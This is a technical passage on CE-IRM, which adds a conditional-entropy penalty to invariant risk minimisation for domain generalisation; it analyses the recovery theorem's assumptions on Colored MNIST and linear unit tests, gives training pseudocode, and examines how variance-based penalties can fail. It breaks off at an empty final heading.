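### The simpler argument for discrete features

Discrete features don't require the entropy power inequality. Suppose that b is not zero. Conditioning on Z_inv cannot raise the entropy, so

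$$H(Z|Y) \ge H(Z|Y,Z_{inv}) = H(bZ_{sp}|Y,Z_{inv}) = H(Z_{sp}|Y) > H(Z_{inv}|Y).$$

Once Z_inv is known, the only uncertainty left in Z comes from bZ_sp. Multiplying a discrete variable by a nonzero number relabels its values without changing their probabilities, so a nonzero b does not affect the entropy. Because Z_inv and Z_sp are independent given the label, we can then drop Z_inv from the condition, and the last step uses the assumption about the entropies. If b is zero and a is not, H(Z|Y) equals H(Z_inv|Y), which is therefore the minimum. The only remaining case, a = b = 0, gives the constant representation and must still be excluded.

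For discrete features, any nonzero weight b on the spurious feature raises the entropy to at least H(Z_sp|Y). The same steps fail for continuous features, because multiplying a feature by b adds ln|b| to its differential entropy. In the uniform and Gaussian example, they would give a lower bound of only 1.419 − 0.347 = 1.072 nats for the equal mixture. This is below the invariant feature's 1.242 nats, so it doesn't show that the mixture has higher entropy than the invariant feature.

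The discrete argument also covers the two-bit example of Ahuja and colleagues, because the invariant bit has the lower conditional entropy. The continuous version excludes this example because the invariant bit always equals the label, so it has no variance within a class and cannot be rescaled to have variance 1.

Extending the entropy power inequality itself to discrete variables would be harder. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis call the search for discrete versions a subtle task. For two independent continuous variables with the same distribution, the inequality implies that their sum has at least half a bit more entropy than either one. This fails for two independent binary variables that each equal 1 with probability 0.9. Each has 0.469 bits of entropy, and their sum has only 0.758.

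### Theorem 1: from the lowest entropy to a limit

The theorem concerns a constrained form of invariant training:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; L_{inv}(g\circ f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(f(X)|Y) \le \gamma.$$

L_inv is the invariance learner's loss, for example the IRM objective, and γ is the upper bound on the conditional entropy. Theorem 1 states that there is a value γ* for which the solution's representation is the true invariant feature up to sign.

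The proof sets γ* = H(Z_inv|Y). By the assumption about the learner, the solution has the form Z = aZ_inv + bZ_sp. The constraint gives H(Z|Y) ≤ H(Z_inv|Y), and Lemma 1 gives H(Z|Y) ≥ H(Z_inv|Y). The two entropies are therefore equal, which by the lemma happens only when b = 0, so the solution is Z_inv or −Z_inv.

This argument doesn't use the value of L_inv. At γ*, only two members of the assumed family, Z_inv and −Z_inv, satisfy the constraint, so minimising any other loss over that family would give the same representation up to sign. This step doesn't use the domain labels either. They matter earlier, because they make it plausible that the learner discards features whose relation to the target label varies between the training domains and returns a mixture of only the invariant feature and the remaining spurious one. If ordinary ERM also returned such a mixture, the theorem would hold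 for ERM too.

The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption about the learner. A flexible network can produce many representations outside the family, including a constant and a copy of its own decision, and both can have a lower H(Z|Y) than Z_inv. The assumption excludes them without explaining why IRM would avoid them. The assumption also cannot hold for every limit γ. Lemma 1 shows that no permitted mixture satisfies the constraint if γ is below H(Z_inv|Y), so "every limit" has to mean every limit from γ* upwards.

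### Choosing the limit

The value that works, γ* = H(Z_inv|Y), is the conditional entropy of the feature the method is meant to find, so calculating it directly would require already having that feature.

Lemma 1 shows what happens if the chosen limit is too high by an amount ε. Rearranging its inequality gives

$$b^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H(Z_{sp}|Y) - H(Z_{inv}|Y)}.$$

A small error in the limit therefore allows only a small amount of the spurious feature, provided that the two entropies are well separated. In the uniform and Gaussian example, a limit 0.01 nats too high gives b² ≤ 0.057, so the Gaussian feature's coefficient is at most about 0.24 in size. Its true maximum is nearer 0.02, because even slight mixing blurs the sharp edges of the uniform distribution and raises the entropy quickly. If the entropies differed by only 0.01 nats, the same error would allow b² = 1, which makes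 the bound useless.

The invariance learner selects the mixture with the lowest loss among those the limit allows. When the invariant features are only partially informative, adding a little of the background can reduce that loss, so the selected mixture may include some. If the limit is high enough to allow every mixture, it has no effect.

If the learner could return only the assumed mixtures, one could find γ* by lowering the limit until training had no solution, because γ* is the lowest limit that any of them satisfies. This would not identify γ* for a real network, which could meet a lower limit by learning a feature that is not one of these mixtures and discards useful information. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues replace the limit with a weighted penalty in the training loss, so they must choose a weight instead of γ.

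### What the theorem leaves unproved

Theorem 1 establishes that a suitable limit exists but gives no procedure for finding it from training data. It also assumes that the learner knows the true distribution in each training domain. A learner with a finite sample can only estimate H(Z|Y), and the theorem does not establish how many examples are needed for a good enough estimate.

Suppose one knows the density p of a Gaussian feature exactly and estimates its entropy by averaging −ln p over n examples. The standard error is about 0.71/√n nats, or 0.07 nats for 100 examples, while the two entropies in the uniform and Gaussian example differ by only 0.176 nats. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 nats takes about 5,000 examples, and in practice one also has to estimate the density.

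The theorem also describes the best solution of the constrained problem but does not guarantee that training will find it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps and can stop at a *local minimum*, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Vrins and colleagues prove that the entropy of a mixture has a local minimum at every source that is not Gaussian, including sources with higher entropy than the best one.

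A spurious feature can therefore be a local minimum even when all four assumptions hold. Let Z_inv be uniform as before, and let Z_sp have a Laplace distribution. At variance 1, Z_sp has an entropy of 1.347 nats, higher than Z_inv's 1.242. But the expansion that Vrins and colleagues derive implies that adding a small amount a of Z_inv to Z_sp raises the entropy by about a²/2. If the representation starts close to the spurious feature, gradient descent on the entropy alone will move it towards that feature.

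Vrins and colleagues show that mixtures can also be local minima when the sources' distributions have several narrow, well-separated peaks. In one example with two-peaked sources, the entropy had a local minimum at weights of about 0.69 and 0.72, close to an equal mixture. Such minima tended to disappear as the peaks widened and overlapped. A background feature could have narrow, separate peaks if it clusters around a few values within a class, such as one for grass and another for sand. CE-IRM's full loss also contains prediction and invariance terms, which may move training away from these minima, but Theorem 1 does not guarantee that they will.

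Recovering Z_inv doesn't guarantee high accuracy in a new domain, because the invariant feature may only partly predict the label, as the digit does in Colored MNIST.

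## Checking whether the assumptions hold for your data

You cannot confirm the recovery theorem's central assumption, H(Z_inv|Y) < H(Z_sp|Y), from training data alone. You can measure how much a feature varies within each class, but you cannot tell which feature is spurious, because a spurious invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every training domain. Identifying it takes outside knowledge, such as a biologist's judgement that the same species also lives on other kinds of ground.

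One can then measure the candidate features. Annotators could record the background in a few hundred wildlife photographs, or an engineer could train one network on crops of the animals and another on pictures with the animals masked out. The results depend heavily on how one encodes each feature numerically.

### Low entropy and tight clusters

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the assumption to mean that invariant features cluster more tightly within each class than spurious ones. For a continuous feature with standard deviation σ within a class, the entropy is

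$$H(Z|Y=y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) + \ln\sigma - J.$$

The first two terms are the entropy of a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. J is the *negentropy*, which Rioul calls "non-Gaussianness". Rescaling the feature does not change J. A feature can therefore have low entropy because its spread is small or because its distribution is far from Gaussian.

The clustering interpretation constrains the spread, σ. The theorem sets σ = 1 for both features, so its assumption constrains only negentropy.

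The two conditions can conflict. Suppose that, within each class, shape is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and background is uniform with standard deviation 1. The entropy of shape is −0.88 nats, against 1.24 for the background. Rescaling both to variance 1 raises the entropy of shape to 1.42 nats and leaves the background at 1.24. Minimising H(Z|Y) over the theorem's mixtures would then select the background, even though shape clustered more tightly before rescaling.

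Nguyen and colleagues took the variance condition from *independent component analysis* (ICA), a family of methods for blind source separation. ICA can recover independent sources by finding the combinations with the highest negentropy, but it cannot recover their scale, because doubling a source and halving its coefficient leaves the observed signal unchanged. Setting each variance to 1 removes this ambiguity without discarding anything ICA could recover. In domain generalisation, the same convention discards the within-class spread that the clustering interpretation relies on. Nguyen and colleagues give no separate reason to expect true features to be less Gaussian than spurious ones.

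The interpretation fits the training code better than it fits the theorem. CE-IRM adapts code from Ahuja and colleagues, who replace the entropy of the representation with its variance. Anyone using that code should also compare the features' variances at the scale the network gives them.

### Coloured digits

Nguyen and colleagues report no entropies for their benchmarks, so the figures below are new calculations from the published constructions.

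AC-CMNIST is the Colored MNIST test described earlier. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues named it in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), using "AC" for "anti-causal" because the label determines the colour.

The digit group (below five or not) has 0.81 bits of entropy given the label, more than the colour has in either training domain. The assumption also fails over the pooled domains, which Nguyen and colleagues use to define Z and Y. There the colour differs from the label in 15% of images and has 0.61 bits of entropy given the label. Describing the digit more finely raises the entropy further, and any feature that determines the digit group has at least 0.81 bits.

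This failure follows from the benchmark's design. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the features have equal total entropy, as these two bits do, their assumption implies that the true feature is more informative about the label. But Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made the label correlate more strongly with colour than with the digit.

CS-CMNIST (CS stands for "covariate shift") creates its spurious correlation by selecting images. In the original two-class version, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues leave the labels clean and pick each colour at random. If an image's colour matches its label, they keep the image with probability 0.9 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other. Otherwise, they keep it with probability 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The colour again differs from the label in 15% of the pooled images, so its conditional entropy is 0.61 bits. The digit group equals the label,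 so its conditional entropy is zero and the assumption holds. The colours have the same statistics as in AC-CMNIST, so the result differs only because the labels here have no noise.

This suggests that, with two equally common classes and one-bit features, the assumption holds if the labels are wrong less often than the spurious feature disagrees with them. If 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, the label error rate must be below 10%. Having experts relabel a sample and note the backgrounds gives an estimate of both rates.

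In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues use a ten-class version in which each digit has its own colour. If one training domain always uses the assigned colour, and the other uses it for 90% of images and picks at random from all ten colours for the rest, then 4.5% of the pooled images have the wrong colour. The conditional entropy of the colour given the digit is about 0.41 bits, compared with zero for the identity of the digit.

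However, the network receives images of handwriting, not class identity. The training domains contain 40,000 images, or about 4,000 per digit. If no two are identical, a representation that distinguishes them all has log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12 bits of entropy within a class. Ten colours have at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, however the benchmark assigns them. The assumption therefore holds for class identity but fails for raw shape.

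The assumptions have to hold for the encoding the network learns. A low H(Z|Y) in a trained network does not show that they do, because Z may reproduce a decision based on colour.

### The linear unit tests

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) propose small synthetic problems that have, by default, five true features and five spurious ones as input coordinates. Each problem also has a "scrambled" version, marked S, that rotates the coordinates at random so that the learner has to find the features first. Nguyen and colleagues use Example 3 and its scrambled version.

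Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem. Each animal coordinate is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.1, and the sum is then multiplied by 0.01. Each background coordinate is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, with the same noise, but is not scaled down. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three training domains. The scaled-down animal coordinates determine the label almost perfectly, but a classifier needs large weights to use them, and gradient descent and most forms of regularisation make large weights hard to reach.

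In Example 3, the label is a coin flip. Each true coordinate is centred on +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, again with variance 0.1, so the classes overlap. Each spurious coordinate has the same variance but is centred on +μ or −μ, and every domain draws its own μ from a standard Gaussian. The true features separate the classes slightly but consistently, while the spurious features usually separate them more, in a way that changes from domain to domain.

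The table shows the entropy of one coordinate given the label, in nats, with the domains pooled. The values for Example 2 assume that the background matches 97% of the time, and they omit the factor of 0.01. The values for Example 3 assume three domains with μ at −1, 0 and 1.

| Coordinate | Original scale | Rescaled to variance 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Example 2, animal | 0.27 | 1.42 |
| Example 2, background | 0.40 | 1.17 |
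| Example 3, true | 0.27 | 1.42 |
| Example 3, spurious | 1.17 | 1.31 |

Both examples satisfy the assumption at the original scale. A cow's background can be grass or sand, which adds to the entropy, and the spurious coordinate in Example 3 has a different centre in each domain. Both examples violate the assumption at variance 1, because the true coordinates are Gaussian within each class and the spurious ones have several peaks. Restoring the factor of 0.01 would lower the animal's entropy at the original scale by another 4.61 nats without changing how much information the coordinate gives about the label.

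In Example 3, the true and spurious coordinates within a single domain are both Gaussian with variance 0.1, so their entropies are equal and the strict inequality fails. Pooling the domains and rescaling to variance 1 reverses the inequality.

The spurious coordinates of Example 3 shift between domains, so an invariance learner could in principle detect them. But with three domains and five spurious coordinates, some weighted sum of the coordinates always has the same centre in every domain, which makes it a spurious invariant feature. This sum is Gaussian within each class even after pooling, so when its variance is 1, its entropy equals that of the true feature and the filter cannot tell them apart.

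With six domains, such a sum generally no longer exists. This agrees with experiments by Aubin and colleagues, in which IRM came close to the best possible error on Example 3 once there was about one more domain than spurious coordinates.

### When the spurious feature is simpler

Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck*, raise the general objection that a spurious feature can have lower entropy than a useful one. They use an information bottleneck to compress the image features a device sends to a server, keeping only what the task needs. They observe that colour in Colored MNIST has lower entropy than digit shape, so a model trained with the bottleneck alone may use colour as a shortcut.

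Whether the objection holds depends on the dataset and on how the features are coded. In the paper's second benchmark, Colored-Object, the label noise is 10%, and the colour departs from its usual pairing in 0.1% of images in one training domain and 30% in the other, or about 15% on average. Under the rule for noisy labels, which extends to several classes if errors are spread evenly, the object's class would have lower entropy than its colour, but the object's raw shape probably would not.

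Their solution is to add an invariance term, λI(Y;D|Z), where D is the domain. I(Y;D|Z) measures how much the domain helps predict the label once Z is known. It is zero when Z is the digit and positive when Z is the colour, because the colour predicts the label more reliably in some domains than in others.

In AC-CMNIST, however, it is only about 0.014 bits for the colour. Knowing the colour leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the label in the pooled data and an average of 0.595 bits within the two domains. Add the new term to the total used earlier:

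$$H(Y|Z) + \beta H(Z|Y) + \lambda I(Y;D|Z).$$

The digit has a lower total than the colour only if λ exceeds about 14(1 + β), so a heavier entropy penalty makes the colour harder to exclude. The entropy penalty does help against a representation that contains both features. The digit alone has a lower total than the two together if λ exceeds about 24 − 49β. (These weights apply to the mutual information itself. Li and colleagues replace it in training with a gradient penalty similar to IRM's, which has a different scale.)

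When the spurious feature has the lower entropy, CE-IRM therefore has to rely mainly on the invariance term to remove it. But, like the IRM penalty, this term has no effect on a colour that matches the label equally often in both domains, and the entropy penalty would still favour that colour over the digit. This is a serious limitation, because CE-IRM is meant to remove the spurious features that are invariant across the training domains.

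True features can also have higher entropy because the label depends on several of them at once. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two independent fair bits. The label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, apart from some noise, and a third, spurious bit copies the label with occasional errors. Given the label, the two true bits together have at least 1 bit of entropy and the spurious bit has at most 1, so the assumption fails for the pair. A network that has already compared the two bits could represent the result as a single bit. Without noise, that bit would have no entropy given the label.

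Learning that comparison may be the hard part. Networks show a *simplicity bias*, meaning they tend to rely on the simplest features that reduce training error. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) cites evidence that a network's use of a feature depends on how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it.

Their own experiments show that the simpler feature does not always have lower entropy. They trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the parity of the largest integer matched the parity of the sum. Coded as single bits, this shortcut has 0.47 bits of entropy given the label and the true feature has none, so the assumption holds. Yet the shortcut is simpler, because it uses the parity of one integer instead of all five.

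None of the 30 one-layer models with a single attention head learned the true rule. With two layers and two heads, 23 of 30 learned it at some point in training. The imbalance seemed to help these larger models, since none of them learned the rule when the shortcut was right only half the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that examples the shortcut already explains soon stop affecting training, which gives the exceptions more influence. They did not add an entropy penalty, but their results mean that, for the filter to work, a low-entropy coding of the true feature must exist and the network must be able to learn it.

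### Dependence within a class

The theorem requires the true and spurious features to be independent given the label. This could easily fail for animals. Shaggy Highland cattle often graze on moorland and dairy breeds on green pasture, so within the class "cow", the animal's appearance helps predict the background.

If your training data has annotated backgrounds, you can test whether animal and background features are independent within a class. This involves training a classifier to predict the background from animal crops of that class, then evaluating it on held-out pictures. If it does better than always guessing the most common background, the features are dependent. If it doesn't, they may still be dependent, because the classifier may have been too weak or the sample too small.

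Nguyen and colleagues attribute CE-IRM's success on CS-CMNIST to independence given the label. But AC-CMNIST also has this property, because its colours depend only on the label and independent noise, and CE-IRM did poorly there. The entropy assumption is a more plausible explanation because, for simple codings of the digit, it holds in CS-CMNIST and fails in AC-CMNIST.

A third variant, which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues call CF-CMNIST ("confounded"), violates the independence assumption. Its colour bit indicates whether the label was flipped, with error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains. In the pooled data, colour has 0.91 bits of entropy given the label and the digit group has 0.81, so the entropy assumption holds. But if you know an image's label, you can tell from the digit group whether the label was flipped, which leaves only 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the colour.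 This dependence weakens the penalty on colour, because adding colour to a representation that already contains the digit group raises H(Z|Y) by 0.61 bits instead of 0.91.

The colour in CF-CMNIST is also easy to overlook, because a search for spurious features that tests them one at a time would miss it. If the two digit groups are equally common, colour helps predict the label only when combined with the digit, by indicating when the digit is unreliable.

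Nguyen and colleagues call it "widely accepted" that true and spurious features are independent given the label, and they list the paper by Ahuja and colleagues among those that implicitly assume this. For fully informative features, however, Ahuja and colleagues' main theorem allows each spurious feature to be a linear function of the true features plus noise, so the two kinds of feature generally remain dependent within a class.

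### Nonlinear mixing

The theorem also assumes that the representation is a weighted sum of the true and spurious features. In Colored MNIST, the pixels are instead a product of the two. In the construction described in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), the generator multiplies the digit image by 1 in one colour channel and by 0 in the other. The result contains exactly the same information as the digit image and the colour bit together. Whether the last hidden layer contains a weighted sum of the features depends on what the earlier layers do.

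Those layers can also make the assumption about entropy fail. In the earlier example, the true feature was uniform, with an entropy of 1.24 nats, and the spurious one was Gaussian, with an entropy of 1.42 nats. A layer with a steep S-shaped response can push the Gaussian values towards two peaks. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the total variance is still 1, the spurious feature's entropy falls to −0.19 nats, below that of the true feature. The spurious feature is still exactly as informative about the label, because the response is reversible.

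Composite pictures offer a partial test of linear mixing. If Z is a weighted sum, replacing grass with sand changes it by the same amount for every animal:

$$Z(\text{cow, grass}) - Z(\text{cow, sand}) = Z(\text{camel, grass}) - Z(\text{camel, sand}).$$

An engineer who has outlines of the animals can cut the animals out, paste them onto both backgrounds, and compare the two differences. A clear mismatch rules out the linear model. Equal differences support the model only for the animals and backgrounds tested. Pasting can also introduce visible edges that the network reacts to.

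If the test fails, the theorem has no ready replacement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest nonlinear ICA but leave it to future work. Ahuja and colleagues propose first recovering the separate features from the input and then applying the linear theory. They add that the best available methods for recovering the features need strong assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

### Checklist

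1. List the features that predict the label, including those that do so only in combination, and ask someone who knows the new domains which relations could change there.
2. Code each feature as the network is likely to represent it, and compare H(Z|Y) for true and spurious features in the pooled training data. Repeat with a finer and a coarser coding.
3. For two balanced classes with one-bit features, check that the label error rate is lower than the rate at which the spurious feature disagrees with the label.
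4. For continuous features, compare entropies both at the original scale and at variance 1. If the true feature is Gaussian within every class, the theorem does not apply.
5. Test whether the true feature helps predict the spurious one within a class.
6. Test for linear mixing with composite pictures, if you can make them.
7. If the spurious feature has the lower entropy, check whether its relation to the label differs between training domains. If it doesn't, look for a domain where it does before relying on either penalty.

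## Adding the penalty to a training loss

CE-IRM adds the conditional entropy of the representation to the IRM loss, with a weight β:

$$\min_h\; L_{IRM}(h) + \beta H(Z|Y).$$

L_IRM already contains the penalty on squared slopes, with its weight α, so setting β to zero gives IRM. A training program cannot evaluate H(Z|Y) directly, because Kirsch and colleagues note that there is generally no way to compute it exactly for a continuous representation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the identity that splits H(Z|Y) into H(Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(Y), drop the constant H(Y), and minimise

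$$L_{IRM}(h) + \beta H(Z) + \beta H(Y|Z).$$

The method takes Z from the penultimate layer, pools the examples from all training domains, and replaces each of the two entropies with a quantity that is easier to compute.

### Estimating the two entropies

For H(Z), the replacement is the variance, which comes from Ahuja and colleagues. At a given variance v, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so a single coordinate has at most ½ ln(2πev) nats. This bound rises with v, so lowering the variance lowers it. For a vector with d coordinates and variances v₁ to v_d, the inequality ln v ≤ v − 1 gives a bound in terms of the variances themselves:

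$$H(Z) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{d}\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,v_k) \;\le\; \tfrac d2\ln(2\pi) + \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k.$$

The second inequality is tight only when every variance is 1. The variance form also weights coordinates differently from the logarithmic form. Halving a coordinate's variance always lowers its logarithmic bound by 0.35 nats, but it lowers the sum of variances by 50 if the original variance is 100 and by only 0.005 if it is 0.01. A variance penalty therefore acts mostly on the coordinates with the largest numerical scale.

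The loss replaces H(Y|Z) with the cross-entropy of a decoder q that predicts the label from Z. Any decoder gives an upper bound on H(Y|Z), and training the decoder tightens the bound. This is a *variational* estimate, meaning that it replaces an unknown distribution with one that can be optimised. Nguyen and colleagues take it from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), which made the bottleneck trainable by gradient descent in a neural network. That method uses a random encoder, which computes Z from the input and a separate noise variable so that gradients can pass through the sampling step.

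### One training step

In the pseudocode below, f is the network up to the penultimate layer, g is the last linear layer, and the logits are the raw scores that g outputs before they become probabilities.

```
for each training step:
    for each domain i:
        draw a batch (x_i, y_i)
        z_i      = f(x_i)
        logits_i = g(z_i)
        R_i      = cross_entropy(logits_i, y_i)
        slope_i  = derivative of cross_entropy(t * logits_i, y_i) at t = 1

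    Z, Y = all z_i and y_i, pooled across domains
    V    = sum over coordinates of the variance of Z
    C    = cross_entropy(q(Z), Y)

    loss = sum over i of (R_i + alpha * slope_i^2) + beta * (V + C)
    update f, g and q with the gradient of loss
```

For one example with logits l₁ to l_K, predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K and true class y, the slope is Σₖ pₖlₖ − l_y, and slope_i is the average over the batch. Using this formula avoids differentiating twice.

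We can work through the loss with a batch of four pictures. Let Z be a single number, and let the classifier assign each picture the probability σ(wZ) of being a cow, with w = 1. The batch has a cow at Z = 1 and a camel at Z = −1 from domain A, and a cow at Z = 3 and a camel at Z = −3 from domain B.

The risks are 0.313 in domain A and 0.049 in domain B, and the slopes are −0.269 and −0.142. With α = 1, the IRM loss is the sum of the risks and the squared slopes, 0.313 + 0.049 + 0.072 + 0.020 ≈ 0.454. The pooled mean of Z is 0, so its variance is (1 + 1 + 9 + 9)/4 = 5. If the decoder q is the classifier itself, C is the average of the two risks, 0.181. With β = 0.1, the entropy penalty is 0.1 × (5 + 0.181) ≈ 0.518, and the total loss is about 0.97.

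Nearly all of that penalty comes from the variance. If Z had 256 coordinates of this size, summing over them would give a V of 1,280, while averaging would give 5. You therefore can't interpret a value of β copied from another codebase until you know whether that code sums or averages.

Besides the code from Ahuja and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues used a public project, *Pytorch implementation of Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. Its README lists PyTorch 0.3.1, an old version, and gives an example run with beta set to 0.001. In the variational bottleneck, beta weights a bound on the information that Z contains about the input, so it is not interchangeable with CE-IRM's beta. CE-IRM's own code is in a GitHub repository under the username thuan2412. An attempt to open it in October 2026 failed, so what the code computes, including whether it adds noise to Z, remains unverified.

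### The overlap with cross-entropy

The last term of the rewritten objective resembles the task loss. If q is the last layer g and the m domains supply equal numbers of examples, C is exactly the average of the risks. The objective is then

$$\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{m}\Big)\sum_i R^{(i)} + \alpha\sum_i \text{slope}_i^2 + \beta V.$$

Dividing by 1 + β/m doesn't change which solution is best, and it restores the task loss to its usual weight. What remains is the loss of IB-IRM, which penalises total entropy, with smaller weights:

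$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{1+\beta/m}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta/m}.$$

With two domains, α = 100 and β = 10, CE-IRM is the same as IB-IRM with an invariance weight of 16.7 and a variance weight of 1.67. At β = 1,000, the weights are 0.2 and just under 2. Increasing β weakens the invariance penalty relative to the task loss, and the variance weight β′ stays below m however large β becomes. IB-IRM can use any variance weight, so CE-IRM with a shared decoder covers only part of IB-IRM's range.

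The division can still affect training. With plain stochastic gradient descent, multiplying the whole loss by six has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by six. The Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient, mostly cancels this factor. Testing whether CE-IRM improves on IB-IRM requires running IB-IRM with the converted weights and a matched learning rate. If the results differ, something other than the objective is the cause.

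A decoder with its own weights breaks this exact equivalence. The IRM penalty does not apply to it, so it can use features whose relation to the label changes between domains, and its gradient encourages the encoder to keep them. In theory the H(Z) term more than offsets this, because H(Z) and the decoder's term, H(Y|Z), sum to H(Z|Y) up to a constant. But in the training loss a variance replaces H(Z) and a cross-entropy replaces H(Y|Z), so the offset is no longer guaranteed.

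On AC-CMNIST, the version of Colored MNIST with noisy labels, the penalty in the code can reward the network for adding the spurious feature. Suppose that Z already contains the digit group, and the network adds the colour as a coordinate that takes the values +0.1 and −0.1. In the pooled data this raises H(Z|Y) by 0.61 bits, so the exact penalty would discourage it. But the summed variance rises by only 0.01, while the cross-entropy of the best decoder falls by 0.30 bits, or 0.21 nats, so the penalty in the code falls by about 0.20.

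### Shrinking the representation

The penalty missed the colour because its coordinate was small, and a network can shrink any coordinate. In the batch of four, dividing Z by ten and raising the classifier's weight from 1 to 10 leaves every logit unchanged, so the risks and slopes stay the same. The variance falls from 5 to 0.05 and the total loss from 0.97 to 0.48. Training can therefore halve the loss without removing anything from the representation.

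Ahuja and colleagues drop the added noise from their final objective because variance, unlike differential entropy, has a lower bound, which keeps the loss finite. But a network can bring the variance close to its lower bound of zero by shrinking Z towards a point, whatever features Z contains. If nothing restricts the scale of the weights, the variance penalty does not change which predictor is best, and any filtering must come from its effect on the path of training.

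Weight decay, a penalty λw² on the classifier's weights, makes the shrinking costly. Suppose that a coordinate has standard deviation σ and classifier weight w, and that the encoder can rescale it freely. Dividing the coordinate by c and multiplying its weight by c changes the combined penalty to βσ²/c² + λc²w². The best choice of c gives

$$2\sqrt{\beta\lambda}\;|w|\,\sigma.$$

The product |w|σ is the standard deviation of the coordinate's contribution to the logit, which does not depend on scale. Together, the two penalties therefore act like the lasso, which drops variables that reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty. Ahuja and colleagues used a weight-decay coefficient of 0.001 on AC-CMNIST. With that value and β = 0.1, the best c for the batch above is about 4.7, and the combined penalty is 0.045 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling removes much of β's nominal strength.

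Adding noise to Z is a more direct remedy. Kirsch and colleagues use zero-entropy noise, which has a variance of 1/(2πe) ≈ 0.059 in each coordinate, though they point out that any Gaussian noise is enough for the optimisation itself. With a standard deviation of 0.24, the noise hardly affects the original batch, where the nearest example is 1 away from the decision boundary. After Z has shrunk by a factor of ten, the examples are 0.1 and 0.3 from the boundary, and the noise puts about 22% of them on the wrong side.

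For this to work, the classifier must receive the noisy Z during training. Noise that enters only the entropy estimate puts a lower bound on the entropy but doesn't harm the predictions, so the network can still shrink Z without increasing the classification loss. In the proof by Ahuja and colleagues, the noise enters only the entropy, and the norms of the representation map and the classifier must also stay above a positive minimum.

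Another way to fix the scale is to standardise every coordinate over the pooled batch, which sets its variance to 1. V then equals d for every representation and its gradient is zero, so the penalty has to measure something else, such as the variance within each class. Standard batch normalisation layers also multiply each standardised coordinate by a learned factor. This factor has to be switched off because it lets the network shrink Z again.

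### Total and within-class variance

Total variance is also the wrong quantity in another respect. It splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z|Y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z|Y]\big).$$

The first part is the spread within classes, which H(Z|Y) is meant to limit. The second is the distance between the class means, which is needed for classification. In the batch of four, the class means are +2 and −2. The two parts are 1 and 4, so four-fifths of the variance penalty comes from the separation between cows and camels.

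Exact entropies don't have this problem, because moving two equally common classes further apart can raise H(Z) by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and H(Y|Z) falls by the same amount. Variance can grow without limit. If the class means in the batch move out to +4 and −4, the total variance rises from 5 to 17, while the cross-entropy can fall by at most 0.181, its starting value.

One can estimate H(Z|Y) without the rewriting by applying the Gaussian bound within each class. Kirsch and colleagues do this one coordinate at a time, with the sum of ½ ln(2πe Var(Zₖ|y)) averaged over the classes. Using the full covariance matrix Σ_y of class y gives a tighter bound, because it takes account of correlations between coordinates. With their zero-entropy noise added, it simplifies to

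$$H(Z|Y) \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\,\tfrac12\ln\det\big(I + 2\pi e\,\Sigma_y\big).$$

This within-class log-determinant is zero when every class has shrunk to a point and positive otherwise. If two coordinates are exact copies of each other, each with variance 1 in every class, their combined penalty is 1.78 nats, compared with 1.45 for one of them alone. The coordinate-by-coordinate version with the same noise would add their separate penalties, giving 2.89 nats.

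The table applies the measures to the batch and to the two changes discussed above. The log-determinant and the cross-entropy are in nats.

| Batch | Classifier weight | Cross-entropy without noise | Total variance | Within-class variance | Log-determinant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1 | 0.181 | 5 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Z divided by 10 | 10 | 0.181 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Class means at ±4 | 1 | 0.028 | 17 | 1 | 1.45 |

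The log-determinant correctly does not depend on the separation of the classes, but it still falls when Z shrinks, so it also requires the noise in the classifier's input. An alternative is to divide the within-class variance by the total variance. This ratio is 0.2 for the first two rows of the table and 1/17 ≈ 0.06 for the third, so it is unaffected by scale, and minimising it encourages class separation.

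None of these measures works on a dataset that violates the entropy assumption. In the pooled AC-CMNIST data, with both features coded as +1 and −1, the ratio is 0.75 for the digit group and 0.51 for the colour, so a penalty on the ratio would favour the colour.

The within-class variance and the log-determinant also cannot implement the criterion in the recovery theorem, because under the theorem's variance condition each has the same value for every permitted representation. Telling the representations apart would require an estimator that uses more than variances and covariances.

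### Penultimate layer or logits

Ahuja and colleagues tried applying the variance penalty to the logits and to the penultimate layer in both of their Colored MNIST tests, and found that it worked much better on the penultimate layer. In their theory, they minimise the entropy of the output instead, partly because this simplifies the analysis.

Penalising the logits has the advantage that no later weights can compensate if the logits shrink. But lowering their variance makes the predictions less confident, so the penalty conflicts directly with the task loss. At the penultimate layer, the network can discard a coordinate and keep its predictions confident by using the others. A penalty there needs one of the remedies for shrinking, because later weights can compensate for it.

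### Pooled or per-domain estimates

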